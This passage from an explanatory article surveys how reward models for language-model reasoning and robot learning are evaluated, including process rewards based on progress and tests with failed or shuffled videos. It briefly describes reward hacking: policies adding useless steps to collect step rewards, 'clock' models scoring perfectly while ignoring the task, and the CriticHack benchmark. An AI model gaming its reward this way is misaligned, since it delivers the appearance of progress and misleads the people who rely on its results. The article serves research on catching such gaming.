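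The simplest remedy is to compare only solutions to the same problem. Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers per prompt from the same language model and tested reward models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. They mostly excluded prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong. The best reward model picked the correct answer 69% of the time on average, with 79% in mathematics and 59% on difficult science questions. Many others averaged close to 60%.

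*Scoring Verifiers* (2025) rescales the scores within each problem, then checks whether the reward model ranks the best solution first and the worst last. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) draws the equivalent of a monotonicity plot within problems. It ranks the solutions to each problem by reward and plots the share that are correct at each rank, averaged over 83 coding problems and, separately, 27 maths problems. In both plots, the share fell steadily from the top rank down, and the top-ranked solution was several times more likely to be correct than a random one. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this result, because every problem contributes a solution at every rank.

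When there are too few solutions per problem, researchers can group problems of similar difficulty, much as they would group patients with similar risk. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) groups physics questions by how often a fixed language model solves each one in 32 attempts.

### Rewarding steps in mathematics

A long solution raises the same credit assignment problem as a long hospital stay. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer also gives full marks to flawed reasoning that happens to be right in the end. A process reward model scores each step instead.

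Researchers can train the reward model without human grading. They stop a solution after some step, have a language model finish it many times, and record how often the final answer is right. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, the label for that step is 0.6. The reward model learns to predict this chance of success from the problem and the steps so far.

Such a prediction depends partly on how hard the problem is. On an easy problem, the predicted chance of success may be 0.9 before the solver has written anything, so a step that only restates the question also gets 0.9. If the policy is rewarded with this score at every step, it can increase its return by adding useless steps.

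Rewarding progress avoids this problem. The reward for each step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it, as in this made-up solution.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Restates the equation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | −0.10 |

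Restating the equation no longer earns a reward, and the arithmetic slip receives most of the penalty. The total is −0.30, the final result minus the starting chance, because the values in between cancel as they do in medR. This subtracts difficulty as the stroke study subtracted prognosis. A right answer earns a total of 0.9 on a problem with a starting chance of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the starting chance is 0.9.

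Progress also comes closer to ranking the available actions. For the solver that supplied the labels, the average progress from any point is zero, so a positive value means the step was better than that solver's average step. But the values depend on the solver. A very strong one may recover from any mistake, and a very weak one may fail whatever the previous steps were, so in both cases good and bad steps would get the same value.

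Correlating total progress with final answers would be circular, so researchers have to test individual steps. *RLAnything* (2026), which trains AI systems to operate computers, measures how well its step rewards predict the final outcome and how often they agree with a stronger model's judgement of each step. The two results can differ because a failed attempt may contain many good steps. The stronger model can also be wrong, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than a verified answer.

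### Why a clock gets a perfect score

A robot learning to fold a shirt also needs rewards before the end of the task. Many robot reward models take a video of the task and estimate how much of it is complete at each frame. A common check, value-order correlation, measures how well these estimates correlate with the order of the frames in a video of a successful attempt. Researchers usually calculate it on expert videos, according to *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026). A value of 1 means that estimated progress rises with every frame.

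If a model ignores the images and reports 10% progress after a tenth of the video, 20% after two tenths and so on, its value-order correlation is 1 for every video, even if the robot does nothing. A reward of one point for every step a patient is alive has the same fault.

A model that measures progress accurately can have a lower rank correlation with frame order than one that outputs only the elapsed time, which correlates perfectly. Suppose a robot picks up a cup, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on a shelf. The true progress in five frames might be 20%, 50%, 10%, 60% and 100%. A model that outputs these exact values has a rank correlation of only 0.7, because progress fell when the robot dropped the cup.

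A model trained on videos of experts can do well by learning how late in the video a frame comes, because nearly every later frame shows more progress. *RynnValue* (2026) makes this harder by shuffling the frames in half of its training examples and by including rewound sections, in which progress should fall.

### Testing with failed and altered videos

A clock gives failed attempts the same progress as successful ones, so testing on failed attempts exposes it. *RynnValue* uses a test set introduced by *Robometer* (2026), which contains 976 robot attempts from six datasets. The attempts at each task are labelled as failed, suboptimal or successful. The measure is Kendall's τ_a, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the score is the estimated progress in the last frame, a clock gives every attempt 100%,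 so all the pairs are tied and τ_a is zero.

The position paper on bad behaviour data reports an outcome check on real robots. For each task, people rank attempts made by several robot policies, and the researchers compare that ranking with the ranking by return. All the attempts in a comparison have the same instructions and similar starting conditions, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the agreement between the two rankings. A reward function that added the same small amount at every step would rank the attempts by length.

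*Event2Reward* (2026) directly compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Its model identified the successful one with an average accuracy of 95.0% across ten tasks. The 433 pairs came from only 139 attempts, and one task had just two successes. The model was right 92.6% of the time when the success came first in the pair and 99.3% when the failure did, so testing only one order could have given too low or too high an estimate of its accuracy.

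Even when the test set includes failures, a model may detect a failure only at the end. *ViVa* (2026) therefore checks whether estimated progress drops at the moment something goes wrong. The paper also warns that, between the two best models it compared, a higher correlation with progress did not necessarily mean better estimates.

Shuffling a video's frames tests whether a model uses the order of events. *IsoVRBench* (2026) applied this test to reward models that judge AI-generated videos and found a similar weakness. PickScore was the best of 11 models at recognising videos from a better generator, with 81.3% accuracy, but it preferred the original to a version with shuffled frames only 45.0% of the time. VideoReward was best at detecting shuffled frames, with 60.8% accuracy, but only eighth at judging overall quality. Excluding one model that did badly at everything, the correlation between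 the two abilities was 0.40, which is not statistically significant with ten models.

Attempts by an untrained robot are an even harder test. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) found that its model ordered the frames of expert attempts much better than those of random ones, although it was trained on both. Random movements make little progress, so the reward differs little between frames. A robot that learns from scratch starts with random movements, so it has to rely on the reward where the reward is least accurate.

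### Training robots on the reward

In simulation, researchers can also train a robot on each reward model. *RoboReward* (2026) did this and found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and how well the robot learned. This is more encouraging than most results for language models. Its accuracy measure was also more demanding than value-order correlation, because it compared predicted rewards with the simulator's true rewards. Progress rewards were easier to learn well enough to train a robot than rewards for success alone.

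However, a robot's success after training doesn't prove that the reward measured progress correctly. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that success also depends on how the robot explores, how researchers reset it between attempts and what kind of policy it uses. A robot may succeed despite a poor reward because it can easily find a solution by chance, or fail with a good one because it never reaches the useful states.

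Newer benchmarks test rewards in the situations that a policy might create. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026), RoboValue starts from planted failures and separates the cases by whether the robot recovers. CriticHack tests whether a fixed reward model remains reliable when policies are trained to maximise its reward.
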